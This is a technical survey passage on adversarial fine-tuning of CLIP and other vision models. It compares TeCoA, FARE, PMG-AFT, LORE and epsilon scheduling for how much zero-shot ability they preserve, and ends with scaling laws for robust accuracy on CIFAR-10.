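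A measure can also correlate strongly with forgetting within one experiment but only weakly across several. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) tracked how widely CLIP's attention spread over the image as the model learned new tasks. Within a single combination of dataset, model and tuning method, the change in this spread had an average absolute correlation of 0.86 with forgetting. The sign differed between combinations, and pooling them reduced the correlation to 0.36. Weight distance could have the same problem, and two drift curves for one model on Tiny-ImageNet cannot rule it out.

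Researchers still use distance from the pretrained state as evidence of forgetting. *RAFT* (2026), for example, presents a 12.6% smaller weight change in a language model as a sign of less forgetting, though it acknowledges that other factors also matter.

### What narrow training data contributes

Fine-tuning on narrow data can greatly reduce zero-shot accuracy even without attacks. *STABLE* (2026) trained CLIP on a sequence of tasks drawn from CIFAR-100 with the ordinary Adam optimiser, and its zero-shot accuracy on Food-101 fell from 88.4% to 58.7%. This 30-point loss exceeds the attacked model's 22-point loss on the same dataset in the Tiny-ImageNet experiment. Attacks may still cause harm, since the starting models and training schedules differ, but a large loss alone doesn't prove that an attack caused it.

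Like TeCoA's loss on ImageNet, a loss computed on CIFAR-100 does not itself protect abilities the dataset does not cover, such as recognising food. But a feature penalty can protect such abilities even when the training images do not cover them. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied their penalty only to EuroSAT's satellite images, the model's features for everyday objects and traffic signs also stayed close to the original. Narrow data does harm mainly when the loss also leaves the model free to change everything else.

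### Two experiments that found little loss

Two experiments that seem to contradict the usual explanation used a different procedure from adversarial training. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on adversarial examples does not cause catastrophic forgetting. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal et al., 2026) reports almost no change in clean accuracy.

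Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny sought to make a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 behave as if it had never seen a chosen tenth of its training images. For each of these images, the method finds a nearby adversarial example that the network misclassifies, then trains the network on that example with the wrong prediction as the label. When the method had access only to the chosen images and their adversarial versions, the fine-tuned network reached 91.7% test accuracy, compared with 94.3% for a network retrained from scratch without the chosen images.

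Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 correctly labeled ImageNet images altered with blur or random noise instead of adversarial attacks. Accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Training on one type of corruption did not help with the other, and accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images barely changed. The model's internal features also changed little.

The table below compares these experiments with the CLIP result. Its third column gives the share of training labels that the original model would have predicted.

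| Experiment | Altered images and their labels | Already predicted | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, ResNet-18 | Adversarial CIFAR-10 images with the network's own wrong labels | 100% | 91.7% on CIFAR-10 |
| Gao and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | Blurred or noisy ImageNet images with correct labels | 65% (blur) | Almost unchanged on ImageNet |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, CLIP ViT-B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet images attacked afresh, with correct labels | 0.4% | 46.3% on 14 other datasets, down from 60.7% |

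The kind of attack explains part of the contrast. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's labels train the network to be more confident in predictions it already makes, so its outputs hardly need to change. TeCoA's labels train CLIP to reverse nearly all its predictions on attacked images, and the attacker then finds new errors. Blur and noise fall in between, since they do not depend on the model and the ViT already handled most of them.

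One of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's comparisons separates the effect of the images from that of their labels. Test accuracy fell significantly further when the same adversarial images carried wrong labels other than those the network predicted. The damage therefore depended on how far the labels departed from the network's own predictions, and unfamiliar images alone were not enough to cause it. However, the comparison never pairs the adversarial images with their correct labels, as adversarial training does, and learning false labels could itself harm accuracy.

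The starting models also differ. The ResNet-18 had learned only CIFAR-10, and the ViT had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet. CLIP had many more abilities to lose, and its image encoder also had to stay aligned with a fixed set of text embeddings.

Whether the test data come from the training dataset matters at least as much. The clean test images for the ResNet-18 and the ViT came from the same dataset as their training images, and neither experiment tested other tasks. By the definitions used here, both experiments measured same-task clean accuracy and could not have detected forgetting. The CLIP figures come from datasets that were not used for fine-tuning.

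*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) adds that forgetting is greatest when two tasks are moderately similar. In its mathematical model, training on a second task changes the outputs for the first only if the two rely on overlapping features. Forgetting is therefore small when the tasks share no features. It is also small when they are nearly identical, because they require the same outputs. Tiny-ImageNet and Stanford Cars plausibly fall between these extremes, since both require features for cars but only Stanford Cars requires telling models and years apart.

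### Starting from a model with no robustness

If suddenly having to reverse so many predictions causes the damage, a more gradual start should help. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, using six ordinary pretrained models and five small datasets. They trained every weight for 50 epochs against a seven-step version of PGD that sets its own step size.

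With a fixed perturbation budget, many models barely learned the new task. Ordinary fine-tuning raised validation accuracy from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256 (common objects), until about epoch 25 on Stanford Cars, and until after epoch 30 on FGVC Aircraft. Longer delays were correlated with larger losses of clean accuracy by the end of training, with a correlation above 0.9.

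Their remedy, epsilon scheduling, starts with clean images and raises the budget gradually. At epoch t, the attacker's budget is

$$\epsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < 12 \\[2pt] \dfrac{t-12}{25}\,\epsilon_{\text{goal}} & 12 \le t < 37 \\[4pt] \epsilon_{\text{goal}} & t \ge 37 \end{cases}$$

When the target budget is 4/255, the budget at epoch 22 is 1.6/255. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255 under a ten-step attack.

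| Pretrained model and new task | Fixed budget | Scheduled budget |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, Caltech-256 | 68.1 / 41.6 | 78.7 / 41.7 |
| ViT-Base, Stanford Dogs | 56.4 / 20.0 | 70.7 / 15.7 |
| ViT-Base, FGVC Aircraft | 6.4 / 2.8 | 58.6 / 13.2 |
| CLIP ViT, Caltech-256 | 31.9 / 15.5 | 74.8 / 46.6 |
| CLIP ViT, Stanford Cars | 4.9 / 3.0 | 86.7 / 58.6 |

Compared with a fixed budget, scheduling raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and dataset at both 4/255 and 8/255. However, it lowered robust accuracy in nine combinations at 4/255 and two at 8/255. On Stanford Dogs, for example, ViT-Base gained 14 points of clean accuracy and lost 4 points of robust accuracy.

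Raising the attack budget gradually matters as much as starting on clean images. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained on clean images and then switched straight to the full budget, validation accuracy usually dropped back to its starting level and never recovered. In one comparison on Stanford Cars, scheduled training reached about the same loss on attacked images as fixed-budget training but a lower loss on clean ones. Some of the drop in clean accuracy under fixed-budget training therefore comes from the path training takes and is not required for robustness.

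Pretrained models that are already robust need the schedule much less. A robust ViT reached 63.0% clean and 43.3% robust accuracy on FGVC Aircraft with the fixed budget, where the ordinary ViT-Base had failed. With the schedule, it reached 63.5% and 34.8%. But nearly all public pretrained models are non-robust, so most teams cannot start from a robust one.

These failures look much worse than the result for TeCoA, which still reached 74.9% on ImageNet at the same budget. The classifier is one likely reason. Ngnawé and colleagues began with a random final layer, so the attacks could distort the pretrained features before that layer had learned to use them. TeCoA classifies with CLIP's text embeddings, which work from the first step. Dataset size may also contribute, since ImageNet has over a million training images and Stanford Cars has about 8,000.

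Epsilon scheduling can also save some computation. By the earlier count, skipping the seven-step attack for the first 12 of 50 epochs would cut the total by about 20%. But Ngnawé and colleagues measured accuracy only on the new tasks, so it is unknown whether the schedule reduces forgetting. Running TeCoA with a gradually rising perturbation budget and evaluating the encoder on other datasets would test this.

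## Full-parameter training that keeps the model close to the original

Much of CLIP's forgetting occurs because the training objective lacks a term that keeps the model close to its original version. In the main experiments, adding such a term prevented roughly half of the forgetting or more, even though training still updated every weight of the image encoder. TeCoA's objective has no such term, so its results alone cannot show whether a model forgets because all its weights change or because the loss doesn't protect its earlier abilities. FARE, PMG-AFT and LORE each add this kind of term in a different way.

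### How FARE treats a shifted embedding

FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues, takes its training targets from a frozen copy of the original image encoder. For a training image x, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here φ is the encoder being trained and φ₀ is the frozen original. The attack searches for the permitted image z whose embedding under φ is furthest from the clean image's embedding under φ₀, and training then updates φ to bring these two embeddings closer. FARE needs no labels, captions or text encoder.

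This single term encourages robustness and also keeps clean embeddings close to the originals, because the clean image is one of the permitted choices of z. The squared distance between a clean image's new and original embeddings therefore cannot exceed the loss. If training could bring the loss to zero, every training image would keep its original embedding.

For example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and the original encoder gives a photograph of an Audi the embedding (8, 6), which has length 10. The text embeddings are (1, 0) for "sports car", (−1, 0) for "minivan" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Audi", and only "sports car" and "minivan" are classes in the fine-tuning dataset. The table shows four embeddings that the new encoder might give the attacked photograph.

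| Embedding of the attacked photograph | Cosine with "sports car" | Cosine with "Audi" | FARE loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6), unchanged | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0 |
| (8, 5), slightly shifted | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1 |
| (8, −6), mirrored | 0.80 | 0.00 | 144 |
| (16, 12), doubled | 0.80 | 0.96 | 100 |

The cosine with "minivan" is always the negative of the cosine with "sports car", so TeCoA's loss is the same for the unchanged, mirrored and doubled embeddings. FARE heavily penalises the mirrored embedding, which no longer matches "Audi" at all, and the doubled one, whose changed length affects chat models.

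Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that a small shift in a clean image's embedding can change its cosine with any text only slightly:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_0(x), \psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x) - \phi_0(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}$$

A shift of length 1 in an embedding of length 10 can therefore change a cosine by at most 0.2. The cosines for CLIP's candidate classes often differ by much less than that, so the bound does not guarantee that CLIP's predictions stay the same.

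FARE also makes it easier to find the cause of any drop in clean accuracy. Without attacks, its loss would start at zero and training would change almost nothing. The original CLIP therefore serves as the control that the TeCoA results lack, and any drop comes from training on attacked images.

### What FARE preserves

Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on the same images as their ViT-L/14 TeCoA encoders, with the same number of epochs and attack steps.

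| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, robust at 2/255 | 13 others, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA at 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE at 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA at 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE at 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

At 2/255, FARE reduced the average drop in clean accuracy on the other datasets from TeCoA's 13.1 points to 6.1. It was almost as robust as TeCoA to attacks of that size, but less robust to the larger attack. FARE's 4/255 encoder beat TeCoA's 2/255 encoder on the other datasets in clean accuracy and under both attacks, which is evidence that FARE does not keep clean accuracy simply by learning less robustness.

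FARE's main disadvantage is on ImageNet itself, because it does not use the labels. At 2/255, its robust accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 62.3% for TeCoA. TeCoA is therefore the better choice for someone who only needs a robust ImageNet classifier.

Keeping the encoder close to the original also reduces the performance loss in chat models that use it. With FARE at 2/255, LLaVA's average over two captioning and two question-answering tests fell from 76.2 to 71.1, while TeCoA lowered it to 61.6. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, accuracy fell from 37.1% to 31.9% with FARE and to 24.1% with TeCoA.

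Wang and colleagues, who built ΔCLIP, tested the 2/255 encoders on a harder set of datasets, and FARE looks less successful there. Average clean accuracy on fourteen datasets besides ImageNet fell from 72.2% to 63.1% with FARE and to 55.9% with TeCoA. The benefit of FARE varied widely by dataset:

| Dataset | Original CLIP | TeCoA at 2/255 | FARE at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 93.2 | 80.1 | 91.7 |
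| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 50.2 | 70.5 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 31.6 | 14.1 | 26.7 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 51.8 | 70.6 |
| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 47.6 | 53.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 32.5 | 40.6 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 26.0 | 25.3 |

FARE avoided about 70% of the drop that TeCoA caused on cars, aircraft and flowers. It avoided about a quarter of the drop on ObjectNet, about a fifth on ImageNet-A, and none on EuroSAT's satellite images.

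The training images probably explain this pattern. ImageNet contains many ordinary photographs of cars, aircraft and flowers, and matching the original embedding of each one preserves details that the class names leave out. It has few images that resemble satellite pictures or the unusual photographs in ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, so the FARE loss does little to constrain their embeddings.

In these tests, FARE lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by only 1 point, from 75.5% to 74.5%. Accuracy fell much more on other datasets, so FARE reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it, even if robustness itself explains part of the drop.

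### PMG-AFT: matching the original model's predictions

PMG-AFT, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms that compare the model's predictions. If x′ is the attacked version of image x, the loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}(x') + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

As in TRADES, p is a model's list of class probabilities, and θ and θ₀ are the current and original weights. The α term keeps the current model's predictions on the attacked image close to the original model's predictions on the same image. The β term compares the current model's predictions on the attacked and clean images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues set both α and β to 1.

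In the Tiny-ImageNet experiment described earlier, they also added the terms one at a time. The averages below cover Tiny-ImageNet and fifteen other datasets.

| Objective | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (original CLIP) | 60.0 | 17.4 |
| TeCoA loss only | 47.0 | 27.0 |
| TeCoA loss and tie to the original | 58.3 | 28.4 |
| All three terms | 55.7 | 32.0 |

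The loss term that ties the model to the original recovered 11.3 of the 13 points of clean accuracy that TeCoA lost, and it slightly improved robustness. This is the most direct evidence that the objective matters, since nothing else changed.

The full PMG-AFT method, which trains on attacked images while keeping the model close to the original, also caused less forgetting in this experiment than ordinary fine-tuning on clean images without that constraint. It averaged 56.2% clean accuracy on the fourteen other datasets used earlier, compared with 54.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

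The robust accuracies in the table are too high because the PGD attack was weak. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, the original CLIP's average robust accuracy fell from 17.4% to 1.7%, PMG-AFT's from 32.0% to 17.9% and TeCoA's from 27.0% to 10.3%. PMG-AFT was still more robust than TeCoA.

The tie to the original model is a questionable part of the design because it conflicts with the TeCoA term at the start of training. The new and original models are identical at that point, so an attack that fools one also fools the other. The tie then pulls the new model towards the original's wrong predictions, while the TeCoA term pulls it towards the correct label. FARE avoids this conflict because its target is the original model's embedding of the clean image.

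Matching the original's features on attacked images can be worse for clean accuracy than having no tie. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tied the features using squared distance instead of KL divergence, average clean accuracy fell to 38.3%, compared with 47.0% for TeCoA alone. The original encoder's features for attacked images are distorted, which may explain the result, though a badly chosen weight for the term could also have caused it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) matches the new model's predictions on attacked images to the original's predictions on clean ones, and also ties the two models' features on attacked images.

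### LORE: a limit on how far clean embeddings can move

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, start from FARE's loss and add an explicit limit on how far the embedding of a clean image can move:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

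The constraint should hold for almost every image, and ρ sets how strict it is. With ρ = 0.1, an embedding of length 10 may move by a squared distance of at most 10. For the clean photograph in the earlier example, the constraint would allow the slightly shifted embedding but not the mirrored or doubled one.

Nobody can enforce such a constraint exactly on a deep network, so Khodabandeh and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ that rises when the model breaks the limit:

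$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda(x)\big(\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 - \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\big)\Big]$$

If the clean embedding has moved by a squared distance of 30 and the limit is 10, the bracket after λ equals 20, and the next update raises λ. If it has moved by only 4, the bracket equals −6, and the update lowers λ, which shifts training toward robustness. A small network computes a separate λ for each image from its original embedding, which gave much better robust accuracy than using a single λ for all images.

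For each batch, the trainer computes one attack, updates the encoder five times on the same attacked images, and then updates the network that sets λ. The table gives average accuracy on thirteen datasets for ViT-B/32 encoders trained on ImageNet. The original encoder scored 64.0% on clean images. The test attacks were the same size as the training attacks.

| Training budget | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, robust | LORE, robust |
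|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 35.6 | 38.7 |
| 2/255 | 54.1 | 57.0 | 26.7 | 29.6 |
| 4/255 | 44.7 | 50.2 | 18.2 | 22.5 |

LORE's clean accuracy is only slightly higher than FARE's at an attack budget of 1/255, but the gap reaches 5.5 points at 4/255. With large budgets, FARE's clean accuracy drops sharply early in training. LORE limits that drop because λ is high in the first steps. Ngnawé's team addressed similar early damage by starting with a weaker attack and gradually raising its budget.

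The gain in robustness is harder to explain because a constraint can only rule out solutions. The best encoder that meets it therefore cannot have a lower loss on attacked images than the best encoder overall. Khodabandeh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the constraint steers training away from poor solutions where FARE gets stuck.

LORE may also benefit from having trained more than FARE. Both ran for the same number of epochs, but LORE updates its encoder five times per batch, so it gets five times as many updates if FARE makes the usual one. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that raising the number of updates per batch from one to three or five improved both clean and robust accuracy. Running FARE with five updates per batch would show how much of LORE's advantage comes from the constraint.

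This matters most for the largest differences. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a ViT-B/16 trained at 8/255 reached 70.5% clean accuracy with LORE and 26.5% with FARE. With only five epochs on such a small dataset, FARE has few updates to recover from the early drop.

LORE's accuracy on EuroSAT still fell by half, from 46.1% to 23.0%, at a training budget of 2/255, while FARE's fell to 18.4%. Like FARE, LORE controls the encoder's embeddings only for ImageNet images.

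### The cost of a frozen reference model

A frozen reference model adds little computation because it needs only one forward pass per batch and is not used in the attack. The comparison below uses the same units as before, in which an ordinary training step takes 3.

| Method | Units with K attack steps | Units with ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 2K + 3 | 23 |
| FARE | 2K + 4 | 24 |
| PMG-AFT | 2K + 7 | 27 |
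| LORE, five updates per batch | 2K + 31 | 51 |

FARE's extra pass adds about 4%. If the trainer always crops each image the same way, this pass is needed only once per image, and storing the original model's embeddings for all of ImageNet would take about 4 GB for ViT-L/14. PMG-AFT cannot store its targets in advance because it runs the reference model on newly attacked images.

One of PMG-AFT's four extra units comes from the reference model, and the other three come from running the clean batch forward and backward through the model being trained. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured 234 seconds per epoch for ordinary fine-tuning, 551 for TeCoA and 849 for PMG-AFT. These times are almost exactly in the ratio 3 to 7 to 11, the ratio the formulas give for a two-step attack.

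LORE's total is larger because it repeats its updates, and each one runs forward and backward on both the clean and the attacked batch. Khodabandeh and colleagues report that extra updates raise training time only slightly, so the count probably overstates the difference in training time on their hardware. In their tests, a ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet reached 20% robust accuracy in 68 minutes with LORE and 86 with FARE, but a convolutional CLIP encoder trained on ImageNet-100 reached 35% in 63 minutes with LORE and 40 with FARE.

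The reference model adds 4 bytes of memory per weight to the earlier total of 16 with AdamW. For ViT-Large, this is about 1.2 GB on top of 4.9 GB, before activations. The reference model needs no gradients or optimiser states, and the software can discard its activations immediately.

### Newer methods and a matched comparison

More recent methods change the attack, the text or the quantity that the tie to the original model compares. Their reported gains are hard to compare because the models, datasets and budgets differ. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*. They fine-tuned the same ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at 1/255 with several methods, including their own, and tested each model on ImageNet and fourteen other datasets.

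| Method | Clean average | Stanford Cars, clean | EuroSAT, clean | Robust average, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.9 | 52.1 | 38.3 | – |
| TeCoA | 52.6 | 26.6 | 25.3 | 37.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 57.4 | 40.5 | 24.3 | 38.1 |
| FARE | 59.7 | 45.1 | 24.8 | 37.2 |
| Hierarchical fine-tuning | 62.1 | 48.1 | 30.4 | 42.7 |

These results support the earlier findings. PMG-AFT and FARE retained more clean accuracy than TeCoA at similar robustness, and neither helped on EuroSAT.

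The hierarchical method did best without any tie to the original model. It trains on broader categories as well as ImageNet's classes, so a picture of a wolf should also match "canine", "mammal" and "animal". The attack is meant to push images out of these categories at several levels at once. To represent the hierarchy, the method maps embeddings into a curved space where general concepts lie near the centre and specific ones near the edge. It also trains the last layer of the text encoder, which the other methods freeze.

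Tying the model to the original is therefore not the only way to limit forgetting. The broader categories may make the training task less narrow, and letting the text embeddings move may mean the image embeddings don't have to move as far. Dong and colleagues changed both, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

All these methods lost nearly all their advantage at larger budgets. When Dong and colleagues trained at 4/255, average clean accuracy was 37.7% for TeCoA, 37.8% for PMG-AFT, 38.0% for FARE and 38.8% for the hierarchical method. Schlarmann and colleagues found that FARE beat TeCoA by 7 points at the same budget, but they used the larger ViT-L/14 and ten attack steps instead of three. It is unclear which difference matters, so FARE's benefit at 4/255 may not carry over to smaller models or other training settings.

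Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the team behind PMG-AFT, later combined FARE's loss with captions in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. Their training keeps each attacked image's embedding close to its original clean embedding while pulling it towards the image's caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. They argue that FARE alone leaves chat models exposed to attacks on the match between images and text. In one of their examples, LLaVA described an attacked picture of a crane as a giraffe with either the TeCoA or the FARE encoder, but described it correctly with theirs.

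Yu and colleagues keep the new model's attention maps, rather than its embeddings, close to the original's. These maps show which parts of an image match a text prompt. One loss term makes the new model's map for an attacked image resemble the original's map for the clean image, and another keeps the two models' maps similar on clean images. The original maps sometimes highlight irrelevant parts of the image, so matching them can preserve the original model's mistakes. To correct this, the latest version adds a second map based on the prompt "This is not a photo of a" followed by the class name.

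*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) changes the attack instead. Attacks built against a single prompt such as "A photo of a cat" may fail when CLIP compares the image with richer descriptions, so this method's attack targets the image's average similarity to several descriptions. Attacks can also make CLIP more confident as well as less accurate, so *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* aligns both the model's predictions and its confidence on clean and attacked images.

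*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) questions whether to fine-tune on a classification dataset at all. It attributes the encoder's reduced abilities to how far such fine-tuning departs from CLIP's original training on images and captions. Keeping the model close to the original only on ImageNet images cannot fully correct for that, which would explain why FARE and LORE both failed to preserve performance on EuroSAT.

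## How cost and accuracy change with model size

Larger models gain both clean and robust accuracy from adversarial training if they also get more or better training images. The attack multiplies the computation by the same factor at every size, so total computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. The largest experiments measure accuracy only on the training task, so they don't show whether larger models forget more.

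### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They trained eight WideResNet convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million weights. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they generated 5 million to 100 million new ones for each run, enough for a network to see almost every image just once.

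They also varied the quality of these images, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and a score of 0 means they match. Their generators scored between 1.65 and 35.5.

For N weights and D training images, the law is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

A larger model reduces the A term of the loss, and more images reduce the B term. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. With perfect synthetic images, A is 6.69, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. With images from the best generator, B is 7.53 and E is 0.56.

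L is the TRADES loss on test images, so it depends on both clean and attacked performance. A straight line converts it to robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$R = 1.258 - 0.750\,L$$

The table applies both formulas to images from the best generator.

| Weights | Training images | Relative computation | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 million | 1 | 69.5% |
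| 1 billion | 100 million | 10 | 72.1% |
| 100 million | 1 billion | 10 | 72.9% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 100 | 75.4% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | – | 83.7% |

Using a hundred times more computation therefore raises accuracy by about 6 points. The rows with a billion weights or images extrapolate beyond the runs used to fit the formula. The third row's estimate may also be too high, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that small networks did worse than predicted on very large sets of high-quality images and left those runs out of the fit.

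The best use of additional computation is to increase model size and the amount of data at nearly the same rate. With ten times the computation, both should grow about threefold. When the images are poor, adding more of them helps less, so a larger share of the computation should go into the model.

The previous record holder used too large a model by this standard, with 267 million weights, and reached 70.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million weights on more images, and reached 71.6%. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 93.1% compared with 93.3%. They also estimate that a model half the best size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more training computation, and it then takes less computation to run.

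The study's largest network had 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, about 300 million of them distinct. It reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

### Why each weight needs 7,822 operations per image

Bartoldson and colleagues found that adversarial training takes about 7,822ND operations in total. The usual estimate for training language models is 6ND, where D counts tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the 1,300-fold difference between these figures is unrelated to the attack, so the ratio overstates how much more computation adversarial training takes than ordinary training.

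The 6 is the 3 units of an ordinary training step times 2 operations per weight in each unit, one multiplication and one addition. A step with a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss takes 27 units, which is 9 times as many. The remaining factor of about 145 arises because a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the same image.

A WideResNet has three main groups of layers. On a CIFAR-10 image, the filters in these groups cover 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions. Each group has about four times as many weights as the one before it, so the average weight acts at

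$$\frac{1 \times 1024 + 4 \times 256 + 16 \times 64}{1 + 4 + 16} \approx 146$$

positions. This matches the measured figure closely. Vision transformers reuse their weights too, once for each of the 197 vectors in a typical image. A language model also applies its weights to every token, but the 6ND formula already counts the tokens one by one.

Neither factor depends on the number of weights. Doubling the width or depth of a network raises the computation for ordinary and adversarial training by the same proportion.

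### The plateau near 90%

With unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images, the law predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 processors. By their formula, the best use of that computation would be to train a network of about 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion images. Their record run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates the law to a run about 700 million times larger.

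Extrapolating that far makes the result sensitive to small changes in the fit. A second version of the law, which models image quality differently, puts E at 0.52 instead of 0.48. The same conversion then gives a plateau of about 87%, so no amount of computation would reach 90%. The figure of 10³⁰ suggests that enlarging current methods is impractical, but the exact exponent deserves little weight.

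Part of the plateau may come from the test. The team had three members examine the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network, and judged 727 of them invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these invalid images, the network and most of the human participants chose the same wrong class. For example, one attacked image of a horse looks like a dog. Average human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5% if people classified the other 7,371 images correctly.

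Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The close match between the human figure and the predicted plateau could be partly chance, since only three people took part and the attacks targeted the network rather than them. But the invalid images show that 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target at 8/255 on such small pictures.

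### Slower gains with limited data

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic estimate from 320 CIFAR-10 models. They trained WideResNets with 36 million to 266 million weights, varying the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some runs used one million synthetic images. The accuracy of the most robust model at each level of computation C was proportional to C^0.01.

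With that exponent, ten times the computation would multiply robust accuracy by only 1.023, raising 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times the computation, but this estimate is very rough because the published exponent has only one significant digit.

Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts a gain of about 3 points for each tenfold increase in computation at the sizes in the earlier table, roughly twice what Debenedetti and colleagues found. Data probably explains most of the difference. Debenedetti and colleagues had at most a million synthetic images, so additional computation went into larger networks, stronger attacks and repeated passes over the same images. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, it also went into new images. Debenedetti and colleagues found that model size mattered more when training included synthetic data.

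Their curve may also be too pessimistic because their training did not match the best published results. They tried to reproduce a model with a reported robust accuracy of 63.6% and got 59.9% with what they believed were the same settings, and their best model reached 60.1%.

The two studies share an author, a dataset and a family of networks, so they are not fully independent. Both conclude that more computation alone is an inefficient way to improve robustness. Neither supports the idea that generating the attack multiplies training computation by a larger factor in larger models.

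### Clean accuracy at three model sizes

Increasing model size also tends to improve clean accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists two sets of CIFAR-10 models that allow a comparison. Each set comes from a single paper and contains three model sizes trained on the same number of synthetic images. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy at 8/255.

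| Network | Weights | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 83.5 / 56.7 | 87.4 / 58.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 87.3 / 60.7 | 87.5 / 63.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 88.5 / 64.2 | 88.7 / 66.1 |

In both columns, the largest network has the highest clean and robust accuracy. If adversarial training damaged larger models more on the task they were learning, clean accuracy should fall, or at least stop rising, as model size increases.

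Image quality seems to matter more for clean accuracy than the number of images or the size of the network. The previous record holder, also a WideResNet-70-16, trained on 50 million images from a better generator and reached 93.3% clean accuracy, 4.5 points higher than with the 100 million older images. Other parts of the training recipe may have changed too, so the better generator may not account for the whole gain.

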